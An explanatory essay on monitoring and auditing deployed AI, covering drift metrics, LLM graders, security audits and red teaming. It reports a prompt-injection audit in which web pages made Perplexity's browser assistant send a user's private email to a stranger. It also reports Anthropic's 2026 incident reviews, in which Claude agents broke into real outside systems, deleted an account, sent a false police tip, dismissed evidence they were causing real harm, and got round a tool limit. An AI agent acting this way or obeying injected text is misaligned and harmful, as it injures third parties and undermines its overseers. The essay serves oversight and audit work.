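Only the last row directly measures whether the model is right. If the share of high-risk patients doubles, the model may have gone wrong or flu season may have started, and somebody has to find out which.

"Monitoring" often covers much more than this. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the suggestions for what to monitor into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its effects on society. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods for doing it.

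### Kinds of drift

Specialists classify drift by what changes. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a hospital replaces its X-ray scanner and the new images are brighter. In prediction drift, the outputs change. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. If a new treatment works well, patients will recover more often than last year's patients with the same blood results, and the old risk estimates will be too high. The inputs may not change, in which case a monitor that checks only inputs can't detect the drift.

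Drift can also be classified by its source. Population drift comes from a change in the patients, and workflow drift from a change in how staff collect or record data. If nurses start entering blood pressures at the end of a shift instead of at the bedside, the patients are the same but the model is working from old readings. Retraining would be a poor solution to that problem.

### Four systems that nobody changed

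In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. All four had passed their validation tests. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds or purpose during the study, so any change in performance had to come from the conditions around them. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

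The table gives results from validation, from the first six months of use and from the period after that.

| System and what it predicts | Delay before outcomes are known | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
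| C: a diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days, based on scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The AUROC measures ranking, while the calibration slope shows whether a model's probabilities are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. Kopanitsa also gives an intercept for each system, and System A's fell from 0.02 to −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fit, a predicted risk of 80% from System A eventually corresponded to a real risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%.

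Calibration often worsened before the AUROC did, but not always. In systems A and B, the AUROC fell by 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have thought both systems were fine, although the percentages they gave were already wrong. Of the four systems, system D had the largest early fall in AUROC, at 0.03, and the smallest in slope.

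Kopanitsa then found that the calibration slope was more strongly associated with changes in how data reached the model than with changes in the patients. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing data went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the slope. The figure for changes in patient demographics was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the other three systems, the figures were 0.21 to 0.38 for missing data and 0.03 to 0.06 for demographics. In Systems A and B, the data most likely to go missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed.

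Missing and late data also gave earlier warning than outcomes could. A monitor can count missing blood pressure readings as soon as the model runs, whereas the clinics using System C waited up to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Kopanitsa sensibly recommends using data problems as the first warning and outcomes to confirm it. The study found that missing and late data increased before or alongside the loss of calibration, but it did not test an alarm, so it does not show how much missing data should worry a hospital or how many false alarms a given limit would produce.

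The study has other limits. All four systems belong to one organisation, and Kopanitsa does not name them, so other hospitals can't check whether they use the same products. The results are also associations, and missing data rose over the same months in which calibration worsened. Two steady trends will appear related even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa's main regression allows for a trend over time, but the figures are monthly, so each system has at most about 24 data points.

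The systems may also have changed the outcomes they were predicting. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never needs intensive care, the records make the prediction look wrong. Systems A and B, whose calibration worsened most, are the two that prompt staff to act, through a list of high-risk patients and a live alert. Some of their apparent decline could therefore mean they were helping patients. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it.

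### The population stability index

Much monitoring software reduces a change in the inputs to a single number. Banks have long used one called the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people in the data behind a credit score. The monitor sorts records into groups and compares each group's expected share, *e*, taken from a baseline period, with its observed share, *a*:

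PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

Suppose 50% of a hospital's patients used to be under 60, 30% were from 60 to 79, and 20% were 80 or over. Last month the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%. The three groups contribute:

- under 60: (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.022
- 60 to 79: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.3) = 0
- 80 or over: (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.041

The PSI is about 0.06. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change and anything higher as large change, so this shift would not raise an alarm. But suppose emergencies are equally common at all ages, and the model misses half of them in patients over 80 and a tenth in everyone else. Then the share of emergencies it misses has risen from 18% to 22%.

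A more serious failure can produce an even lower PSI. If the equipment on one ward stops sending blood pressures, the share of the hospital's patients without a reading might rise from 1% to 4%. The PSI for missing readings would be about 0.04, even though the model now has no blood pressure for anyone on that ward. Calculating the PSI separately for each ward would make the problem obvious. Pure concept drift leaves the PSI of the inputs at zero, no matter how the hospital groups its patients.

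A harmless change can also set off the alarm. If the hospital opens a unit for older people and the age shares become 30%, 30% and 40%, the PSI rises to about 0.24, even if the model works equally well at every age.

The customary thresholds are conventions and don't reflect the consequences of a change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses a measure that lets the business set its own tolerance for each credit score. Even then, a tiny change can move a result from "stable" to "unstable", so it makes sense to look at the number as well as the label.

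### False alarms

Chance also raises the PSI. When changes are small, each group contributes about (*a* − *e*)² ÷ *e*. In a random sample of *n* records, the average value of (*a* − *e*)² is *e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n*, so each group adds about (1 − *e*) ÷ *n*. With ten groups, the total is about 9 ÷ *n*. A hospital that checks 50 records a day would get a PSI of about 0.18 on average even if nothing had changed.

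In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026), Raj Shekhar Singh measured how often this leads to false alarms. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public dataset about people's incomes, drawing each day's records from the same data so that every alarm was false. Singh set the PSI alarm at 0.2, which the paper describes as the standard industry setting.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
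|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

A large bank would have no trouble with this, but a single hospital ward could get an alarm every day. Staff would soon ignore the alarms, as they do other alerts that are usually wrong.

Other methods did better with small samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distribution of a measurement in two datasets, gave false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 days in 30 at every sample size. It also raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days when Singh had artificially shifted people's ages. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method, gave just as few false alarms but missed nearly all the shifts.

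Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold for testing many inputs at once, greatly reduced false alarms. However, the detailed results list identical numbers with and without the correction, so they do not support the claim.

With large samples, statistical tests have the opposite weakness of detecting changes too small to matter. On two sets of 60,000 records, the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm if the share of patients below any one age differs by about 0.8 percentage points.

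Even correct alarms may not improve a model. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examines models that keep learning from a stream of new data. More correct alarms went with a higher error rate in 12 of 29 set-ups and a lower one in only two. After each alarm, such models often discard some of what they have learned, which may explain the result. The result was sensitive to how the researchers counted correct alarms, and most hospital models do not retrain themselves in this way. It is still a good reason to investigate an alarm before retraining a model.

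There are few studies of false alarms in continuous monitoring. Singh's study uses one dataset and one kind of artificial shift, so the 200-record mark is a rough guide at best.

### What the products offer

Vendors' documentation is good evidence of what they sell, but not of how well it works. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes how its software divides the baseline data into about ten equal groups and compares them with live data. The monitoring company Arize tells its customers that the PSI gives the same result whichever period comes first. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Population Stability Index*, the customer has to group the data first and can choose which inputs to include, so the software won't warn anyone about an input the customer leaves out, such as blood pressure.

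Independent comparisons are scarce too. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) tested three free tools, Evidently AI, NannyML and Alibi-Detect, on two uses. According to the summary in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025), Evidently AI was best at detecting drift in general, and NannyML was best at showing when drift started and how it affected accuracy. The second ability is probably more useful, because not all drift makes predictions worse. But a comparison of free tools doesn't help a hospital choose between commercial products.

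Newton's Tree, a British company, sells hospitals a platform that runs and monitors other companies' medical AI. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried it at two NHS trusts with two products that read chest X-rays. Luis and one co-author, Haris Shuaib, work for Newton's Tree. The service checks the images, the software's findings and how often human readers agree with those findings, without needing the true diagnosis.

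At the first site, the service flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and most of those had a visible problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the researchers had calculated the cut-off from the same images in a way that would flag nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality. To know how well the service picks out poor images, someone would have to check the other 820 for the same problems.

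The service also raised four alarms about the X-ray software's findings. One, for example, was raised because a product reported an unfolded aorta less often than expected. Neither product had changed during the study. The researchers had set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and ran charts for every finding, for both products and in both directions. They acknowledge that some of the four alarms may be due to chance.

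At the second site, four junior doctors each reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Under the researchers' model, agreement with the software rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Luis and colleagues did not have the true diagnoses, so they could not tell whether the doctors had become too willing to accept the software's findings or had learned that it was usually right.

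The study could not report the other two kinds of monitoring for the second site, because the platform kept the raw data for only 30 days and nobody extracted it in time. Any hospital investigating a failure months later could have the same problem. The study was meant to show that hospitals can run the service, and it does, but it does not show that the service would detect a real decline in the X-ray software's performance.

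### Using one language model to grade another

A chatbot's input is free text, which has no predefined categories to count. Monitoring products for language models typically record each prompt and answer, along with the delay and cost. Some also track embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to detect when users start asking about new subjects. Panellists at a webinar described in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) said that drift in embeddings can lead to significant errors.

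These products often use a second language model to grade the quality of answers. The appliance shop could have the grader check whether each of its chatbot's answers agrees with the returns policy. The grader can read far more answers than the shop's staff can, but its mistakes distort the results.

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 2% are wrong. The grader catches 90% of the wrong answers but also marks 5% of the good ones as wrong. It will flag 180 wrong answers and 490 good ones. The shop's dashboard will show an error rate of 6.7%, more than three times the real rate, and 73% of the flags will be false. If the shop knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

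(0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

To find out, staff have to grade some answers themselves, including a good number of wrong ones, which are rare in a random sample. They should do this again whenever the company behind the grader updates it, because the update may change the chatbot's score even if the chatbot stays the same.

A grader that reads only the conversation also cannot detect what happened next. If the chatbot tells a customer it has issued a refund but the payment service has timed out, the answer still looks correct.

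### What a vendor cannot see

A monitoring vendor works from the data its customer sends. It may be able to show that blood pressures are arriving late, but only the hospital knows that it changed its shift pattern last week. The vendor also can't measure accuracy unless the hospital supplies outcomes, and it has no data on patients the model never scored.

The hospital therefore has to choose what to measure, how big a change matters, who receives the alarm and what that person may do about it. Kopanitsa argues that every alarm should have an agreed response, such as recalibrating the model, correcting the workflow or suspending the system. Without one, monitoring only describes the problem. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, an American non-profit, similarly urges hospitals to settle how they will detect failures and who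 can take a device offline. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use.

Vendors' commercial interests affect how they describe monitoring. *The Governance Gap* (Raha, 2026), written by a vice-president at the health technology company CitiusTech, presents real-time monitoring as a replacement for "obsolete" periodic audits. But the Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model was a one-off audit, and a monitor looking for changes could easily have missed the weakness it found, as well as the QRISK2 fault.

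Newton's Tree can more credibly call its service independent because it did not make the X-ray products it monitored. But it has an interest in showing that its monitoring works, so a hospital should want to see a trial by people with no stake in the company. The testers could introduce known faults, such as missing blood pressure readings from one ward, and count how many the service detects and how many false alarms it raises.

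### How many US hospitals monitor their models

The best figures come from an American Hospital Association survey, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the US health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their patient records. Of those hospitals, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after putting them into use, and 58% had done so for most or all of them. Another 18% did not know, leaving about 3% that said they had done neither.

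The lower figure, 58.1%, is the share of hospitals that monitored most or all of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives it as the share that monitored their models, without that qualification, so it is easy to misread.

The 79% probably makes monitoring sound more thorough than it is. The survey asked about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model once, a month after launch, could answer yes. Only about half of the hospitals responded, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this. The person who answered was usually in charge of the hospital's computer systems and may not have known what each department did.

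Hospitals with fewer resources monitored less. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 62% of those belonging to a larger group monitored most or all of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. Of all the hospitals that used predictive models, 74% held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them, and 25% held four accountable. Sharing responsibility may bring in more expertise, but it also makes it easier for each group to assume that another is dealing with an alarm.

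The survey's questions about monitoring covered only predictive models. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026), Richwine, Everson and Nong report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital could monitor all its risk scores without checking whether those notes are accurate.

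## Auditing in the manner of computer security

The methods described so far mostly look for accidental failures, while a security-style audit starts by assuming that someone wants the system to fail. An attacker has many ways to cause a failure, because machine learning systems take in web pages, photographs, datasets and even whole models from strangers.

### How auditors make the list

Auditors usually begin with a threat model. They name what is worth protecting, such as money, private messages or a service that has to keep running. They divide the system into trust zones, groups of parts that can rely on each other, and mark every point where data crosses between zones. At each crossing they ask who could tamper with the data and what an attacker would gain.

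For the appliance shop's chatbot, the things worth protecting include the refund budget and customers' addresses. Untrusted text enters through the chat window, and also through product reviews if the chatbot reads them to answer questions. Anyone who can post a review could then write instructions that the chatbot reads during somebody else's conversation. Staff who think of refund fraud as something a customer does in the chat would probably miss this.

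The auditors then read the code and settings around those crossings, often with scanning tools, and attack a working copy to see which weaknesses are real. Finally, they rank the flaws they found, and tend to rate how hard each one is to exploit. An FMEA team would ask how often each cause occurs, but that is difficult to estimate for an attack, which may never happen until someone publishes instructions and then happen every day.

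### WhatsApp's message summaries

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. But the language model that writes its optional summaries of unread messages runs on servers belonging to Meta, WhatsApp's owner, which could let Meta read the messages. To prevent this, Meta runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the server's hardware that even Meta's staff should not be able to look into. Before a phone sends any messages there, it checks a digital fingerprint of the software inside.

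Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine WhatsApp Private Processing before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by six consultants over four weeks in February 2025, totalling 12 engineer-weeks. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design and threat model, six on the infrastructure and four on the application's code. They had the full source code and could run the system alongside software they had modified to misbehave.

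The threat model treats the client, Meta, as the main potential attacker. It lists eight kinds of people who might attack the system, starting with Meta's engineers and including staff at chip makers and app stores. It also describes 15 scenarios that the auditors considered, such as an engineer having lasting physical access to the servers or slipping malicious code into a release.

The auditors reported 28 findings, and later checked Meta's fixes.

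| What Meta did | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed it | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Fixed part of it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Left it unfixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

In one of the high-severity findings, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. An insider could have used those settings to run other code inside the sealed environment, and phones would still have received a correct fingerprint. In another, the proof that a server sent to a phone was not tied to that connection, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have kept reusing its proof. Meta fixed both. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) adds that negative testing, which checks what happens when a component misbehaves or an input is malicious, could have caught many of the issues.

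None of the 28 findings concerned what the model wrote. About five involved software close to the model, such as the file format that stores it, and most of the rest could have come from an audit of a system with no model in it. This is partly because the auditors agreed to exclude seven scenarios, including prompt injection, in which someone writes text that gets a language model to follow their instructions instead of its owner's.

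### A second team on the same system

Meta also hired NCC Group, another security firm, which worked on the same service during the first half of 2025. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report 115 person-days of work, about twice the effort of the first team. They made 21 findings, of which they rated three medium, 14 low and four informational. They did consider prompt injection, and found that a member of a group chat might use it to extract messages sent before that member joined. They rated this finding low, and Meta fixed the problem.

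The two lists of flaws in this system, with 28 and 21 findings, can be compared in the same way as the hospital teams' lists of antibiotic failures. Judging by titles and descriptions, five pairs of findings appear to describe the same flaw, though a generous reader could find nine. With five matches, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 28 × 21 ÷ 5, or about 118 flaws, of which the two lists together contain 44. With nine matches, it gives about 65, of which they contain 40.

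Both estimates are probably too high. The firms' different scopes reduced the overlap, and so did Meta's fixing of flaws while they worked, since one team may have had no chance to find something the other had already reported. Still, the small overlap is a good reason to expect that a third team would find something new. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that no such review could be exhaustive, even with more time.

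The teams also disagreed about how serious some flaws were. Both noticed that the phone did not properly check which security patches a server's chip had. Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits rated this high, and NCC Group rated it low. Their scoring methods partly explain the difference, because NCC Group combines impact and difficulty in one score, while Trail of Bits rates them separately and thought this flaw hard to exploit. The methods don't explain the ratings for another flaw that both teams appear to have found, which was that the signed records certifying approved software never expired. NCC Group rated that medium, and Trail of Bits called it informational.

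### An audit of an image detector

YOLOv7 is a free program that finds objects in pictures and video. Academics wrote it, but companies use it too. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports 12 findings from four engineer-weeks of work for Trail of Bits: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. All five high-severity findings could let an attacker run commands on a victim's computer, in some cases through a model or configuration file the victim had downloaded.

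Eleven of the 12 were ordinary software problems. The other was that converting the model for deployment could change its answers, so the model a company used might differ from the one it had tested. The auditors worried that an attacker could hide malicious behaviour in this difference. The difference can also do harm without an attacker, so Torc tests its models again after moving them to the truck.

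Crighton and colleagues concluded that the code was unsuitable for uses such as self-driving cars. They did not measure whether YOLOv7 can recognise a pedestrian, and they did not have time to check in detail whether the code implements the models as the published papers describe. The same audit could have found no problems in a securely written program that failed to detect children at dusk.

### Harms that need no attacker

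Heidy Khlaaf, one of the YOLOv7 auditors, had described this limit a few months earlier. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from the world, from safety, which prevents the system from harming the world. Security engineers therefore concentrate on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A threat is one kind of hazard, so a safety analysis can include a threat model, but a threat model isn't designed to cover hazards that nobody causes on purpose.

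The WhatsApp audits show how a security audit can overlook harm that involves no attack. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest that a model trained specifically for summarisation might write better summaries than the general-purpose model Meta chose, but say that this affects only quality and "does not increase risk to end users". That is reasonable only if risk means somebody reading your messages. Suppose a family is discussing a sick father in a long group chat, and the summary leaves out the "don't" in "don't give Dad his evening tablets". He may get a double dose even though no message has leaked and nobody has attacked the system.

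The two fields overlap more than the slogan suggests. A leaked message harms a person, so the WhatsApp audits were partly about harm to the public. YOLOv7's auditors found that a malformed image could crash the program, and a faulty camera might produce such an image as easily as an attacker. Khlaaf accepts that the fields overlap, especially on privacy, and that security flaws can lead to harm, but objects to treating a threat model as a complete list of harms.

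Khlaaf also objects to borrowing security scoring methods such as DREAD, which rates a security flaw on several scales. These methods are subjective even for their original purpose, and they were designed to rank vulnerabilities rather than injuries.

### Writing down where a system is meant to work

Khlaaf's remedy begins with a written operational design domain, which states the conditions a system is meant to operate in. The idea comes from self-driving cars, which may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf thinks that assessing a general-purpose model for every possible use is hopeless, and that each intended use needs its own assessment.

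The proposed description has five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors ask what hazards could arise from each combination of these. The example below puts the family's missing "don't" into Khlaaf's format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: choice of model |
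| Hazard | A summary reverses the meaning of a message |
| Trigger | Somebody gives a medical instruction in a long group chat |
| Application | Communications |
| People | The relative who reads the summary, and the father |
| Part of the system | The trained model |
| Protected characteristic | Health status |
| Assets | None |
| Possible effect | A dangerous double dose |
| Severity and frequency | Catastrophic and remote (1D) |
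| Mitigation | Link each line of the summary to the original message, and show messages about medicines in full |

The code 1D pairs a number for severity with a letter for frequency, which avoids the misleading multiplication in an FMEA's risk priority number. The letter is still a guess, because estimating how likely an AI system is to fail remains an unsolved problem, according to Khlaaf. "Remote" is also ambiguous, because an error that is very unlikely in any one summary could happen every week in a service with millions of users.

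A written domain might limit the summaries to catching up on social chat and exclude medical instructions. Hardly anyone would read it on their phone, so the limit has to be built into the product, as in the last row. Meta would also find it hard to learn how often summaries go wrong, because the privacy protections that both firms tested stop it from reading the messages and checking the summaries against them. It would have to use invented conversations or ones that people had volunteered.

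Going through every combination is also a lot of work, since Khlaaf's main subheadings give more than 5,000 even for one application. Most would be irrelevant, and a sensible team would skip them, but coverage would then depend on the team's judgement again.

### Red teaming at Microsoft

Khlaaf also complains that AI companies misuse the term "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term now means probing a model for harmful output, which Khlaaf says is closer to stress testing. The complaint is fair, but this kind of probing can find harms that a threat model would leave out.

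Microsoft's red team works this way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. It has tested how a chatbot responds to someone in distress and whether an image generator reproduces gender stereotypes. It has also found conventional security flaws, such as an outdated component in a video-processing product.

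Bullwinkel and colleagues note that red teaming can show that a failure is possible but, unlike a benchmark, doesn't measure how common it is. Automated tools let a team try many more prompts, but people still have to judge which results are harmful, particularly across languages and cultures. The work is never finished, and its realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible.

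In April 2025 Microsoft published a separate taxonomy of failures in AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. The company drew the first entries from red teaming its own agents. Specialists elsewhere in Microsoft then reviewed and added to them, and outside practitioners commented in interviews. The taxonomy distinguishes safety failures from security failures, and failures new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. Gathering entries this way is a better start than relying on one team's imagination, although the list will lean towards the kinds of agent that Microsoft builds.

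### Scope, pay and permission to publish

An auditor paid by its client has a reason to be tactful if it wants another contract. It also depends on the client for information. Hess and colleagues, for example, based their threat model on Meta's design documents and on conversations with Meta's experts. The client's priorities can affect how flaws are ranked, too. The YOLOv7 report uses definitions that Trail of Bits wrote with clients in mind, and under them a flaw can be rated "low" because the risk is small or because the client has not called it important.

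Meta compares well here. It paid two firms to treat its own staff as attackers, and both reports are public, including the flaws Meta chose not to fix and its reasons. But the public sees only the audits that clients allow to be published. Trail of Bits tells prospective customers that it turns novel issues into public research, but that research is not a full report on one client's system. Published audits can't show how secure the average system is, because companies have good reason to keep embarrassing reports private.

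Permission to publish can also take a long time. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an April 2025 audit of Perplexity's AI web browser, before its launch. The account came out the following February, with an endorsement from Perplexity's head of security. The auditors built web pages that could make the browser's assistant send a user's private email to a stranger when the user asked for a summary of the page.

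One of these attacks worked only because the auditors had made spelling mistakes in it. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent, so a test using only the corrected version would have missed the failure.

Perplexity says the audit helped it close the gaps before launch. But PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that several outside groups found serious flaws of the same general type between August and October 2025. Chaikin and Sahib described one of them in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, which is building a competing assistant, so they had a motive to look hard and publish quickly. It is unclear whether they found something the audit had missed or a new form of something Perplexity thought it had fixed. Blocking four known attacks does little to prevent new ones if the assistant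 still can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's.

### Bug bounties and flaw reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Unlike an audit, it has no end date, and it can attract people with skills that no single firm has. Meta planned one for the WhatsApp system. Hess and colleagues recommended giving researchers tools to run copies of the software themselves, and warned that the public could not rebuild the software from published source code, which makes it hard to check what the software really does.

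The company still decides which reports earn money. A bounty programme for security flaws might not pay for a report of the missing "don't", since nobody broke in. Some companies have tried bounties for harms such as bias, but Khlaaf criticises proposals to rank those reports with security scores.

People who report flaws without an invitation also risk losing their accounts or being sued, because an AI company's terms of service may forbid the probing that finds flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies accept reports of all kinds of flaw, not just security ones, and promise a legal safe harbour to people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It also recommends a standard report form and a shared way to pass reports on, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

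Alpha-Omega, an initiative that supports open-source security, published the results of audits of AI projects whose maintainers had not been told in advance. The auditors reported the flaws privately and left the projects' names off the individual findings. This gives maintainers time to fix the flaws, but users can't tell from the published results whether they should worry about a project they use.

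People who report flaws need someone to report them to, even when they are well protected. The YOLOv7 audit had no client, so nobody could narrow its scope or stop its publication, but nobody had agreed to fix the flaws either. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) records four messages to the program's maintainers between May and July 2023. The maintainers never replied, and the flaws were still there when the auditors published them that November.

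## Searching records of what AI agents did: Anthropic's reviews of 2026

In July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Unlike the YOLOv7 auditors, who knew whose program had the flaws, the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them in October.

Claude was working as an agent, using tools and websites to carry out a task. The appliance shop's staff would need only an afternoon to go through everything their chatbot can do. If they gave it a web browser and asked it to find out why a supplier's kettles were late, it could do anything a website lets a visitor do, such as place an order, cancel a delivery or complain to a regulator. An STPA team would then have to ask its four questions about every action available on every website the chatbot could visit. Taxonomies of agent failures like Microsoft's provide headings, but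 nobody can list every action that belongs under them.

The people affected are also different. A customer who gets a wrong refund has an order number and knows whom to call, but the owner of an unrelated website may never learn that an agent was there. An STPA team would normally draw its boundary to exclude that owner. The developer's own record of the agent's work is often the best evidence of what happened.

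### A test network that was not closed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. Each test required a model to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret information. The same outside partner built all the tests. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

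| Model | What it did outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded users' details and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
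| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | The model realised its target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's machine and read one person's details | The model used up its allowance of text |

The table describes the most aggressive of the four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, yet no person or alarm stopped any of the four runs in the table.

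The assumption that the network was closed probably made other precautions seem less necessary. The models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, an omission that would matter much less on a closed network. Defense One (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting in July that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts, which record what the models wrote and did. An FMEA team that considered these precautions one at a time could easily have missed that they all depended on the same assumption. Somebody could have checked that assumption with little effort by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment before each run.

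The early version of Opus 4.6 also had no working way to stop. After accidentally making its practice target unreachable, it tried to abandon the task, but the command had no effect because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times during the run.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, staff found another set of tests with internet access while gathering transcripts for METR, an evaluation group that had agreed to investigate independently. The search had missed these tests, which included the fourth incident, from January.

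The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe. Even with this smaller set, if Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

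Finding all four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search is thorough. If a search catches a fraction *r* of such incidents, its chance of catching all four is *r*⁴, which is still about 5% when *r* is 0.47, so a search that misses half of all incidents could have passed this check by luck. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it began the wider search. A harder check would be to plant invented incidents of other kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

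Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a similar exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave to Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, so better isolation of tests that are meant to be offline would not have prevented this.

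Anthropic also misread the transcripts at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Staff later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

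The new interpretation changes what belongs on a list of failure modes. Closing the network is the remedy for the entry "the test network was open", but the entry "the model explains away signs that it is doing real harm" also requires testing the model, because it could do the same on a network that is meant to be open.

### A wider search for smaller failures

Anthropic then looked for less serious behaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the findings into four categories. The examples below follow Park's (2026) Korean summary of the review for the PyTorchKR programmers' forum.

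| Category | Example | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Using a software flaw to run commands on a server | A university's analysis tool did not work, so Claude ran its calculations on the university's server | Tests of web research and science, and an internal test |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Claude sent an invented tip to a police site | Tests of computer use, and internal use |
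| Reaching data that requires a token or a fee | Claude took map data directly from a local government's server | A test of expert knowledge, and internal use |
| Using link-shortening services to get round a limit in its own web tool | Claude shortened addresses that were too long for the tool | Use inside the company, where staff first noticed it |

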